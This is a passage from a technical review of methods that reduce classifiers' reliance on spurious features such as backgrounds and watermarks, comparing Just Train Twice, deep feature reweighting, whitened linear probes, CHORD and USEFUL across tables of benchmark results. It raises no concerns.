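Just Train Twice tries to find the exceptions without labels by training a model briefly and giving extra weight to its mistakes. Which shortcut it corrected depended on when that first model stopped, because the mistakes changed as training continued. After one pass over the data, the standard network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After a second pass, they matched each in about 71%. Stopping after one pass reduced the background gap to 8.1 points but widened the object gap to 13.3. Stopping after two reduced the object gap to 5.3 points but widened the background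 gap to 23.3.

CutMix, a general-purpose augmentation that pastes a patch of one training image into another, also widened the background gap to 45.0 points and the gap for both features to 86.5.

### How the last-layer ensemble works

Li and colleagues designed the ensemble for cases where someone knows which spurious features exist but has no labels for them on individual images. It has four steps:

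1. For each spurious feature, make edited copies of the training images in which that feature has changed. For UrbanCars, one edit swaps backgrounds between the classes and another swaps objects. Keep the unedited images as well.
2. Train a shared network with several last layers, each of which learns from only one kind of image (background swapped, object swapped or unedited).
3. Train one more last layer to recognise which edit an image has had. Block its training signal from the shared network, which might otherwise learn to encode the spurious features.
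4. For a new image, combine the predictions of the last layers from step 2, giving more weight to those whose edit the image seems to resemble.

The layers are separate because edits can conflict. For example, repainting a photograph in another style removes the original texture but may leave a watermark as visible as before, or more so. A single layer trained on all the edits then has to fit images that push it toward different rules.

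### A watermark in ImageNet

The same researchers also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training images of cartons (cardboard boxes) carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton images in the validation set has one. ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% accuracy over all classes.

The ImageNet-W test set adds a semi-transparent Chinese watermark to every validation image. On it, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

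That 26.7-point fall in accuracy probably overstates how much models rely on this shortcut. The average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, and some of the fall may come from text covering the object. The rise in accuracy on actual cartons is better evidence that models use the shortcut, since covering a carton with text should otherwise make it harder to recognise.

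CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, also recognised cartons 12 to 16 percentage points more often with the watermark, although it was not trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found similar watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP. A larger dataset does not remove a shortcut if it contains the same correlation.

They then tested edits against three shortcuts at once, retraining only the last layer of ResNet-50. The background column shows how much accuracy falls when the background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class.

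| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Fall with watermark | Rise on cartons with watermark | Fall on stylised images | Fall with random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 76.4% | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark added at random | 76.3% | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture changed | 75.9% | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background changed | 76.0% | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All edits, last-layer ensemble | 76.3% | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

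Each single edit reduced reliance on the shortcut it targeted and slightly increased reliance on another. These increases are much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results. The carton class has only 50 validation images, so its rise from 30 to 36 points amounts to a difference of three images. The other increases are about half a point or less.

The ensemble improved all the measures with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Both of its main parts helped. When the researchers averaged the last layers equally, without recognising the edit, the watermark lowered accuracy by 17.8 points instead of 6.2. A single last layer trained on every edit did nearly as well against the watermark (a 6.7-point drop) but worse on stylised images and random backgrounds.

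### Why correcting one feature can hurt

Alavi explains the effect with the log-odds rule introduced earlier, which adds up the features' weights. A spurious feature is "covered" if edits make it random in every training image. A covered feature gives no information about the label, so its weight becomes zero. If the features err independently given the label, the other weights do not change.

For images where the core feature is right, the total in favour of the correct label is therefore

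core weight + weights of uncovered features that agree − weights of uncovered features that mislead

and the prediction is correct if this total is positive. The worst group is the one where every uncovered feature misleads. Covering another feature removes one of the subtracted weights, so it can only help that group. In a group where the newly covered feature had been pointing to the correct label, covering it removes an added weight. The prediction becomes wrong if the total was positive but no larger than that weight.

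One of Alavi's examples has a core feature that is right 80% of the time and three spurious features that are right 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Suppose these are a bird, the background, a watermark and a coloured border. Their weights are 1.386, 2.944, 1.992 and 0.405. When only the watermark misleads, the total is

1.386 + 2.944 − 1.992 + 0.405 ≈ 2.74

and the prediction is correct. Covering the background removes the 2.944, which leaves −0.20, and the prediction becomes wrong. The model gives the watermark the same weight as before, but the background no longer outweighs it.

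| Features covered | Total when only the watermark misleads | Total when only the background misleads | Total when all three mislead | Best in-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 0.84 | −3.96 | 96.2% |
| Background | −0.20 | 3.78 | −1.01 | 88% |
| Background and watermark | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0.98 | 80% |

Covering only the background makes the prediction wrong in two groups where it had been right, one where only the watermark misleads and one where both the watermark and the border do. Worst-group accuracy stays at zero, although the worst total rises. Covering the watermark as well makes every total positive, and the border can stay uncovered because the bird outweighs it. In general, it is enough to cover the shortcuts with the largest weights until the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined.

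In-distribution accuracy falls at each step, and this part of the drop is unavoidable. The 80% in the last row is the accuracy of a model that uses only the bird.

Alavi proves that the same additive rule holds in a second setting, where every feature predicts the training labels perfectly and gradient descent runs for a very long time. In this setting, the weights depend on the features' size rather than their accuracy. Both proofs are for linear models trained entirely on edited images. In simulations with only half of the images edited, covered features kept some weight, and only 35% of the predicted declines occurred.

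Edits can also mistakenly change the core feature while leaving the label the same. Suppose the background and watermark are covered, but a third of the edits replace the bird with one of the other class. The bird then matches the recorded label only 60% of the time, the same as the border, and can no longer outweigh it. If the border is covered too, the bird remains useful until half of the edits are bad. Covering more features therefore allows a larger share of edits to be faulty before the bird stops being useful.

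### Tests on trained networks

Alavi tested the theory on the Waterbirds variant described earlier, in which the background matches the label 95% of the time and a watermark matches it 90% of the time. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the results are averages over five runs.

Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark misleads. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background misleads. Worst-group accuracy still rose, from 66.5% with standard training to 93.4% with the background covered or 85.8% with the watermark covered. Covering both raised it to 98.2% and lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.4 points.

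Faulty edits did more damage under partial coverage, as predicted. With only the background covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits replaced the bird. The theory's original limit for this case, 10% of edits, was too high because it did not account for the smaller number of waterbirds. After seeing this failure, Alavi added a correction for class imbalance that lowered the limit to 3%.

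The cat-and-dog task with four added features was a harder test, because the animal alone supports an accuracy of only about 73%. Its weight is roughly 1, while each spurious feature, right 95% of the time, has a weight of 2.94. A single uncovered feature should therefore be enough to outweigh the animal. Alavi trained networks with all 16 combinations of covered features and measured accuracy on all 16 groups:

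| Number of features covered | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 70.9% |

Partial coverage barely helped here, and it redistributed errors on a large scale. When the newly covered feature had pointed to the correct label and another, uncovered feature still pointed to the wrong one, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction.

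The simple rule made one wrong prediction, that a group would not change if all its misleading features were already covered. Such groups lost 8.5 points on average, mostly when the last feature was covered. The prediction depends on the animal always being clear, but in many of these small photographs it is not. The remaining spurious features had been producing the right answer on unclear images, and covering them removed that benefit.

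Alavi then added four more features, making eight, and covered only the original four. Accuracy on images where only the new features mislead fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of such images and improved in none. Covering only the new four had a similar effect on the original ones, where accuracy fell from 98.0% to 48.6%, so learning to ignore one set of spurious features did not help the network ignore the other.

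Having many shortcuts also makes each one harder to find. An obvious test is to randomise one feature and count how many predictions change. With eight features, the other seven usually kept the prediction the same, and this test found nothing in three of five runs. Measuring how much the network's scores changed, rather than counting changed predictions, found all eight in every run.

Alavi also rebuilt UrbanCars and covered both of its spurious features with exact edits. This gave 97.3% in-distribution accuracy, compared with 98.5% for standard training, and slightly higher accuracy where both features are misleading. Just Train Twice repeated the pattern from the original study, with a background gap of only 1.2 points and an object gap that widened from 10.1 to 16.4 points. Group DRO with labels for both features had 95.0% in-distribution accuracy, compared with 91.6% in the original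 study, so part of the earlier loss came from the training set-up.

### Does the model rely more on the remaining features?

"Amplifying" a shortcut can mean that the model gives the remaining feature more weight, or that the feature's weight stays the same but there is less to offset it. Accuracy gaps cannot distinguish the two, because in both cases the model fails more often when the remaining feature is misleading.

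The log-odds theory needs only the second explanation, but trained networks sometimes show the first as well. In one of Alavi's runs with four features, the standard network barely used the faint grating, and randomising it changed the network's scores by only 0.08 on average. After the other three features were covered, the network learned to use the grating, which it had barely needed before, and randomising it changed the scores by an average of 2.97.

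In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found signs that shortcuts compete in ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. Networks trained with informative backgrounds did worst on images with altered backgrounds and watermarks, and those trained with informative watermarks did better. Networks trained with both were in between, which suggests that the watermark had reduced reliance on the background. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak shortcut may increase reliance on a stronger one. But they compared networks trained on different data and did not remove a shortcut from any of them.

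### Can a model learn to ignore unseen spurious features?

All these experiments correct for particular spurious features. Another approach is to train a model on so many kinds of spurious feature that it learns to rely less on them in general. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* with vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

The examples come from real mistakes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then flagged the errors that might come from a spurious feature, and people checked these and kept 194. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

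To test each suspected cause, the researchers generated ten images with the spurious feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept a case if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points higher in accuracy on the images without the feature. This left 124 types of spurious correlation, each with its original question and ten generated images that contain the feature.

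All 15 models tested scored below random guessing (40.7%) on the original questions, and the best reached 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, they scored between 64% and 85%. The low scores are partly due to how the original questions were selected, especially for GPT-4o, which had already got every one of them wrong.

The researchers then fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 80% of the types, including those used for validation, and tested them on the rest. The table shows averages over five random splits.

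| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen types | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen types | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original spurious questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated spurious images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated and ordinary | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

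Training on generated images more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on types it had not seen and nearly doubled Llama's. Each test had only about 25 original questions, so a single question changes accuracy by about four points, but that is too little to explain gains of about 40 points.

Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14.0 points for Qwen and 16.6 for Llama. For Qwen, the change would raise overall accuracy only if spurious questions made up at least about a quarter of the total. The researchers traced only 194 of the 55,911 questions in the source benchmarks to a spurious feature, but that count includes only questions that misled GPT-4o.

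Yang and colleagues examined the trade-off further by varying the mix of training data while keeping its size the same. They started with only ordinary questions and replaced them with generated spurious ones in steps of 20%, adding whole types at each step so that the test types stayed unseen. As the share of spurious questions rose, both models improved on unseen types and got worse on ordinary questions. The researchers suggest that some of the models' accuracy on ordinary questions had come from shortcuts.

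That is plausible, since a shortcut often gives the right answer. But the added questions also replaced real photographs with generated images, which may explain some of the loss. When Qwen trained on the original questions, which use real photographs, it gained 10.4 points on unseen types and lost nothing on ordinary questions. Llama lost 6.9 points with the same data, so the loss varies between models.

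The models may also have learned a simpler rule, which is to avoid the answer suggested by the most prominent part of the image, because that answer is wrong in every spurious training question. A model following this rule would improve on unseen spurious questions and do worse on ordinary ones, as these models did. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching images without the spurious feature would help distinguish this rule from better attention to the scene, because a model that merely avoided the obvious answer should do badly on those images.

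### Why the two sets of results differ

Alavi found that covering four features made the network perform worse when four others were misleading, while Yang and colleagues found large gains on unseen types. The results may differ partly because "unseen" means different things in the two studies. A corner patch and a stripe have little in common, so learning to ignore one gives a network no obvious way to recognise the other. Yang and colleagues' 124 types fall into six categories, and two of these, visually dominant objects and objects that often occur together, account for 70% of the types. A model tested on an unseen type had therefore usually trained on others in the same category.

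The two experiments also differed in whether using the uncovered features reduced the training loss. In the eight-feature task it did, because those features still matched the label in 95% of the training images. The vision-language models had learned the held-out correlations earlier, and using them did not reduce the loss on the fine-tuning data in this way. Fine-tuning only had to weaken a general tendency to rely on shortcuts.

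Pretraining is probably not the main reason. The ResNet-50 in the two-feature Waterbirds test was pretrained and could already recognise birds well, yet covering the background still made it less accurate on images with a misleading watermark. CLIP models showed the same pattern.

Alavi's experiments on language fall between the two. A language model rewrote MNLI sentence pairs in 12 ways, such as changing names, adding negation or altering word overlap, while keeping the label the same. Training BERT on all 12 raised its HANS score from 59.0% to 64.7% and barely changed its MNLI score. The rewrites rarely produced pairs like the difficult ones in HANS, so some of this gain may be transfer. Product of experts, which targeted the HANS shortcuts directly, produced a much larger gain, reaching 69.8% on HANS, but lowered the MNLI score by 1.3 points.

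The order of the edits mattered too. In a version that added one kind of edit at a time, the first kind, which lengthened the second sentence, lowered the HANS score from 59.0% to 56.6%. The score rose to 62.3% only after the model had trained on six kinds. Testing the first edit alone would have made the approach look harmful.

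## Is the bias in the learned features or in the last layer?

In the ImageNet watermark experiment, retraining only the last layer of a trained network greatly reduced its reliance on a shortcut. This could not have worked if the network had learned only shortcuts.

An image classifier such as ResNet-50 works in two stages. Most of its layers turn the photograph into a list of numbers, the learned features. For each class, the last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may not have learned the core feature, so that none of the numbers reflects the type of bird. Or it may have learned the feature, but the last layer gives it too little weight.

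If the features already describe the bird, a small balanced set of images can correct the last layer after training, in minutes, and there is little reason to intervene earlier. If they don't, no last-layer weights will help, and the correction must come earlier, in the data or in the training of the features.

### What biased networks have learned

To test this, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of birds on matching backgrounds. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey.

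| Training images | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any waterbirds on land, yet it classified birds on grey backgrounds almost as accurately as the network trained only on such images. It had learned the core feature, but the background was overriding it. The last row also shows that backgrounds can lower accuracy just by being unfamiliar, since that network could not have learned a background shortcut from Waterbirds.

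These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned the core feature there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks on Dominoes, a family of datasets like the MNIST–CIFAR images described earlier. The top half of each image shows a 0 or a 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label. Depending on the dataset, it shows one of two digits that are harder to tell apart, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

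When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the networks had 0% worst-group accuracy. The researchers then froze the features and fitted a new last layer on balanced images. This gave high worst-group accuracy when the bottom half showed harder digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks. When the top digit matched in 95% or 99% of training images, the new last layer came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the bottom half alone, for all three kinds of image. So a network can rely entirely on the simplest feature and still have learned a more complex one.

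### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this test into a debiasing method, deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, and record the remaining layers' features for a held-out set of images that do have group labels.
3. Keep every image from the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others.
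4. Fit a logistic regression to these features, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the weights.

Refitting the last layer on training images worked much less well than refitting it on held-out images. This is likely because the network has memorised the exceptions in its training set, so its features can separate those images without describing the bird.

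The table gives in-distribution accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard training | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% / 74.9% | 94.2% / 92.9% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.3% / 46.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MNLI | 82.8% / 65.9% | 82.1% / 74.7% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% / 55.6% | 87.2% / 70.1% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

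Retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy about as much as group DRO did, with fewer group labels. It also lowered in-distribution accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Some of that loss may be unrelated to the spurious feature, because retraining on balanced images also changes the class proportions. Only about 15% of people in CelebA are blond, for example, compared with half in the balanced images.

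Last-layer retraining was less effective against texture bias. Retraining ResNet-50's last layer on stylised ImageNet images raised the share of choices based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Retraining the last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

Kirichenko and colleagues also measured reliance on shape in the network that had trained on both kinds of image and then on photographs. Its better accuracy, robustness and object detection had seemed to support shape as a shared cause, but it based only 20.5% of its choices on shape, slightly fewer than the standard network. Greater reliance on shape therefore cannot explain its gains, though it may have learned better shape features that its last layer did not favour.

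### Does group DRO learn better features?

Group DRO corrects the whole network during training, so it could improve the features as well as the last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) separated the two effects in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by refitting the last layers of group DRO networks and normally trained networks on the same balanced data. If group DRO had learned better features, its networks should still have performed better after refitting.

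On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. Refitting the last layer changed these to 91.1% and 90.0%. The researchers repeated the comparison on other image and text datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, and with methods that reweight groups or classes. No method's features beat those from standard training by more than one or two points. Most of group DRO's gain therefore comes from better weights in the last layer, and refitting that layer after standard training can achieve the same gain.

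The choice of pretraining had a much larger effect on the features. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. Standard training followed by refitting the last layer gave ConvNeXt, a newer pretrained network, 97% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. On satellite images, where the groups are regions of the world, the same approach reached only 50%.

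### When the core feature is noisier than the spurious one

In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label, while the background doesn't match the label 5% of the time. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) argue in *Freeze then Train* that last-layer retraining works there because the core feature, the bird, is less noisy than the background.

One analysis uses a two-layer linear network. Training error is lowest when the network puts a share *b*/(*a* + *b*) of its weight on the core feature and the rest on the spurious one, where *a* is the variance of the noise in the core feature's relation to the label and *b* is the variance of the noise in the spurious feature. The core feature gets 80% of the weight if the spurious feature has four times the noise variance, and 20% if the reverse is true.

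Suppose the network can learn only one feature, a mixture of the core and spurious features in these proportions, and that the spurious feature then becomes pure noise. The new last layer can only scale the mixture. If the mixture is 20% core, the layer has to multiply it by 5 to give the core feature its full weight of 1, which gives the noise a weight of 4. If the mixture is 80% core, the layer multiplies it by 1.25, and the noise gets a weight of only 0.25.

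Ye and colleagues prove a similar result for wider networks. If *a* is smaller than *b*, the error after retraining approaches a limit of at most 1 + *a*/*b* times the lowest possible error. If *a* is larger, the error can be many times the lowest possible, and the multiple grows with *a*/*b*.

They tested this on Waterbirds by flipping some labels so that the bird predicted the label less reliably, while the background was still wrong 5% of the time. They started all the networks from ImageNet weights and refitted the last layer on held-out images with the same label noise. The test labels were correct. The last column uses the pretrained features without further training on birds.

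| Wrong labels | Standard training, unbiased / worst group | Freeze then Train, unbiased / worst group | Pretrained features, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% / 95.0% | 94.9% / 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 91.3% / 90.8% | 92.9% / 92.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 89.4% / 87.6% | 92.9% / 92.4% | 93.1% |

(The groups here are the two backgrounds, not the four combinations of bird and background, so these scores are not comparable with other Waterbirds results.)

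Standard training improved the features when the labels were correct, but with 10% wrong labels it made them worse than before the network saw any Waterbirds images. The core feature was there at the start, but training on the task partly replaced it with the background, and refitting the last layer afterwards could not fully restore it.

Freeze then Train protects the pretrained features before this can happen. Without using labels, it finds the main directions in which they vary and freezes these as a quarter of the final features. Standard training then learns the other three quarters, and a new last layer combines them all. With 10% wrong labels, this raised unbiased accuracy on Waterbirds by 3.5 points and worst-group accuracy by 4.8 points. With correct labels, it lowered both by about half a point. On CelebA, it never improved worst-group accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

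The researchers created this noise artificially, and there may be few datasets in which a spurious feature matches the recorded label more closely than the core feature does. One example would be the X-ray mark described earlier, which matches the recorded diagnosis even when that diagnosis is wrong.

### Features that mix the core and the spurious

Even without noisy labels, a single learned feature can respond to both the core and the spurious feature. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) looked for such features in a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. To fill that missing group, the researchers pasted patches into some of the malignant images used for retraining and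 testing.

| Group | Standard training | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| **Average over test images** | **90.1%** | **87.4%** |
| **Average over groups** | **80.9%** | **89.5%** |

Accuracy rose by 21 points on malignant lesions without a patch, which had been the worst group. Benign lesions without a patch then became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%. Average accuracy on the test images fell because more than three quarters of them are benign.

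The retrained layer gave zero weight to 96% of the learned features. Le and colleagues examined which parts of the image individual features responded to. Some of the dropped features responded mainly to the patch, and some of the kept features responded only to the lesion. Other kept features responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. No last-layer weight can separate the two responses of such a feature, although a combination of several features might.

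This evidence comes from a few example images, and Le and colleagues caution that their maps may be inaccurate. The new last layer may also have learned to recognise pasted patches, since every patch on a malignant image was pasted in. This could explain why the retrained network was most accurate on malignant lesions with a patch. A network that still took a patch as a sign of a benign lesion should be least accurate on them.

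### Retraining one layer or the whole network

Alavi compared two versions of a standard network, one that kept its features and retrained only the last layer, and one that retrained the whole network. Both used the same kinds of edited images, in which the known spurious features no longer matched the label. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Task | Pretrained on ImageNet? | Standard training | Last layer only | Whole network |
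|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, with background and watermark | Yes | 66.5% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| Waterbirds | Yes | 74.1% | 87.7% | 94.0% |
| UrbanCars | Yes | 20.0% | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Cats and dogs, with four added features | No | 0.0% | 19.0% | 71.3% |

On the birds with a watermark, retraining only the last layer gave 92% of the improvement from retraining the whole network, so the network had mostly learned to recognise the birds but wasn't using what it had learned. On cats and dogs, retraining the last layer gave only 27% of the improvement. Alavi concludes that the network trained from scratch never learned the core feature.

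That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Deep feature reweighting also leaves a standard network's features unchanged, but it reached 43.6% on the cats and dogs, so the features probably contained more about the animals than we would infer from the 19.0%. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, though, so the new last layers still relied on the added features.

The tasks also differ in ways other than pretraining. The cat-and-dog task used a smaller network, smaller photographs and more spurious features, and its core feature is much harder to learn. The Dominoes networks were not pretrained either, but most of them learned the core feature well enough for a new last layer to use it.

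Retraining only the last layer also lowered in-distribution accuracy more than retraining the whole network did. On Waterbirds, in-distribution accuracy was 98.0% with standard training, 96.6% after retraining the last layer and 97.9% after retraining the whole network. On UrbanCars, the figures were 98.5%, 94.6% and 97.3%. Retraining the whole network was better on both measures, so at least 1.3 points of the loss from last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and 2.7 points on UrbanCars were avoidable.

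These results seem to conflict with those of Izmailov and colleagues, who found almost no benefit from correcting the features. This is probably because group DRO gives more weight to the few exceptions already in the training set, and a network can learn little more from those. Edited images put thousands of birds on new backgrounds, which gives the earlier layers new information to learn from. Correcting the features may therefore help only if the correction adds information.

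### Correcting the last layer without group labels

Deep feature reweighting needs a balanced set of images with group labels. Two papers from 2026 propose methods meant to work without these labels while keeping the learned features fixed.

In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) rescale a network's features before fitting a linear classifier (a linear probe) to them as a new last layer. As in Bombari and Mondelli's regression theory, such a classifier tends towards small weights and so relies more on the features that vary most.

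Whitening removes this preference by rotating and rescaling the features so that each has a standard deviation of 1 and no two are correlated. In the researchers' synthetic data, the spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time and the core feature always does, apart from slight noise in both. When many noise features are added, their theorem gives the core feature an influence of about 0.97 after whitening and the spurious feature about 0.02, regardless of the spurious feature's original scale.

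On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over the same classifier without it. Unbiased accuracy also rose on both Waterbirds and CelebA, so the worst group's gain was not offset by losses in the other groups. In-distribution accuracy may still have fallen. Whitening before deep feature reweighting improved results further on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MNLI.

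The MNLI results are also relevant to whether simplicity bias is a shared cause. Whitening made the classifier rely less on the directions of highest variance, as intended, but neither worst-group nor unbiased accuracy changed significantly. Negation words may not be a simple feature in the sense of lying along those directions, and a model may need them to judge whether one sentence contradicts another.

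CHORD, the method in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), instead tries to find the exceptions. It uses features from several other pretrained networks to mark examples that look more like another class than their own. Some of these will just be odd examples, so CHORD shrinks the differences between marked and unmarked examples in the original network's features, and keeps a marked example only if it then moves back to its own class. CHORD then trains a new last layer on batches in which half the examples come from those it kept.

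| Dataset | Standard training, average / worst group | CHORD, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 95.5% / 93.1% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 90.8% / 89.1% |
| MNLI | 82.1% / 68.1% | 81.4% / 75.3% |
| CivilComments | 92.3% / 57.1% | 88.2% / 80.5% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 89.8% / 31.2% | 81.6% / 71.4% |
| CREMA-D (emotion in speech) | 77.1% / 59.6% | 77.1% / 67.0% |
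| MEAD (emotion in speech) | 60.5% / 48.4% | 61.2% / 52.8% |

The other networks do contribute, since replacing their suggestions with random ones lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 89.1% to 75.3%. Like deep feature reweighting, the method works only if the frozen features contain the core feature.

Average accuracy fell on five of the seven datasets, by as much as eight points on the chest X-rays. The two speech datasets were the exceptions, with no loss on CREMA-D and a small gain on MEAD. Li and colleagues also grouped the CREMA-D recordings by the speaker's sex, by race, by age in two ways, and by sex and race together. One new last layer, fitted without any of these labels, raised worst-group accuracy in all five groupings, by 4.7 to 11.9 points. Average accuracy hardly changed, so the model's errors were spread more evenly across speakers rather than reduced overall.

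## Can changes early in training raise both robustness and accuracy?

Last-layer retraining leaves a network's features unchanged, but a correction earlier in training could change which features the network learns. Networks tend to learn the simplest predictive feature first, as in Shah and colleagues' slab experiments, and may then memorise the exceptions instead of learning the core feature. If the network learned the simple feature more slowly during that first phase, or learned the others faster, it might rely less on the shortcut and also classify ordinary test images more accurately.

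### Why early outputs reveal a spurious feature

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, work out when a spurious feature takes over early training. For a simplified model of a very wide network, they prove that it dominates at first if

β<sub>s</sub> × (2α − 1) > β<sub>c</sub>

where β<sub>s</sub> and β<sub>c</sub> are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. With α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the background dominates if it is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the bird.

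Early in training, the network's loss, averaged over random starting weights, is then below that of a coin-flip guess (ln 2, about 0.69) on examples with a matching background and above it on the exceptions. The outputs therefore separate the two groups, regardless of how hard the birds are to recognise.

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, had already proved a similar result and built a method on it, called SPARE. It uses the network's outputs early in training to find the groups, then changes how often training draws examples from each. SPARE's worst-group accuracy was up to 21.1% better than earlier methods', and it ran up to 12 times as fast. The accuracy figure covers only the worst group, so it doesn't show how SPARE affected in-distribution accuracy.

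Early outputs show which feature the network learns first, and that may not be the one that needs correcting. On UrbanCars, Just Train Twice corrected for either the background or the object, depending on when its first model stopped training. A core feature that is easy to learn would also produce the same signal as an easy spurious one.

### USEFUL: duplicating the examples a network learns late

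Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, applied the same idea to ordinary image datasets, where the training and test data come from the same distribution. A large network can fit its training set in many ways, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that it often memorises the examples whose features it learns late. Showing it those examples more often could help it learn features that also work on new images, even though the training distribution would no longer match the test distribution.

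Their method, USEFUL, has four steps:

1. Train a network briefly, for about 8 of 200 passes over the data on CIFAR-10 or 20 of 200 on CIFAR-100.
2. Within each class, divide the examples into two clusters according to the network's outputs.
3. Duplicate every example in the cluster with the higher average loss.
4. Go back to the original starting weights and train on the enlarged dataset.

On CIFAR-10, the duplicated cluster contained about 30% of the images. Many showed only part of an object, or a small object against a large background. The table gives test error for ResNet-18. The second row is for training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM, explained below) instead of standard gradient descent.

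| Training on CIFAR-10 | Error without USEFUL | Error with USEFUL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient descent | 5.07% | 4.79% |
| SAM | 4.23% | 4.04% |
| SAM with strong image augmentation | 4.06% | 3.49% |
| Standard, with classes of very unequal size | 10.01% | 9.53% |
| Standard with MixUp (blended images), 10% wrong labels | 7.20% | 6.64% |

The gains are small, but USEFUL also reduced error on all four other image datasets. Duplicating randomly chosen examples worked considerably less well, so longer training does not explain the result. Some of the 0.28-point gain in the first row may come from tuning, because the researchers tried six stopping points for step 1 and kept the best.

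How the examples were given more weight mattered as much as which examples were chosen. Doubling their loss instead of duplicating them gave an error of 5.33%, worse than training on the original data, even though both methods give each example the same average influence on training.

Just Train Twice also did slightly better than standard training on CIFAR-10, with an error of 4.89%, although it lost 15 points of average accuracy on CelebA. So giving more weight to late-learned examples doesn't always lower in-distribution accuracy. However, CIFAR-10 has no strong planted shortcut, so the network has less accuracy to lose.

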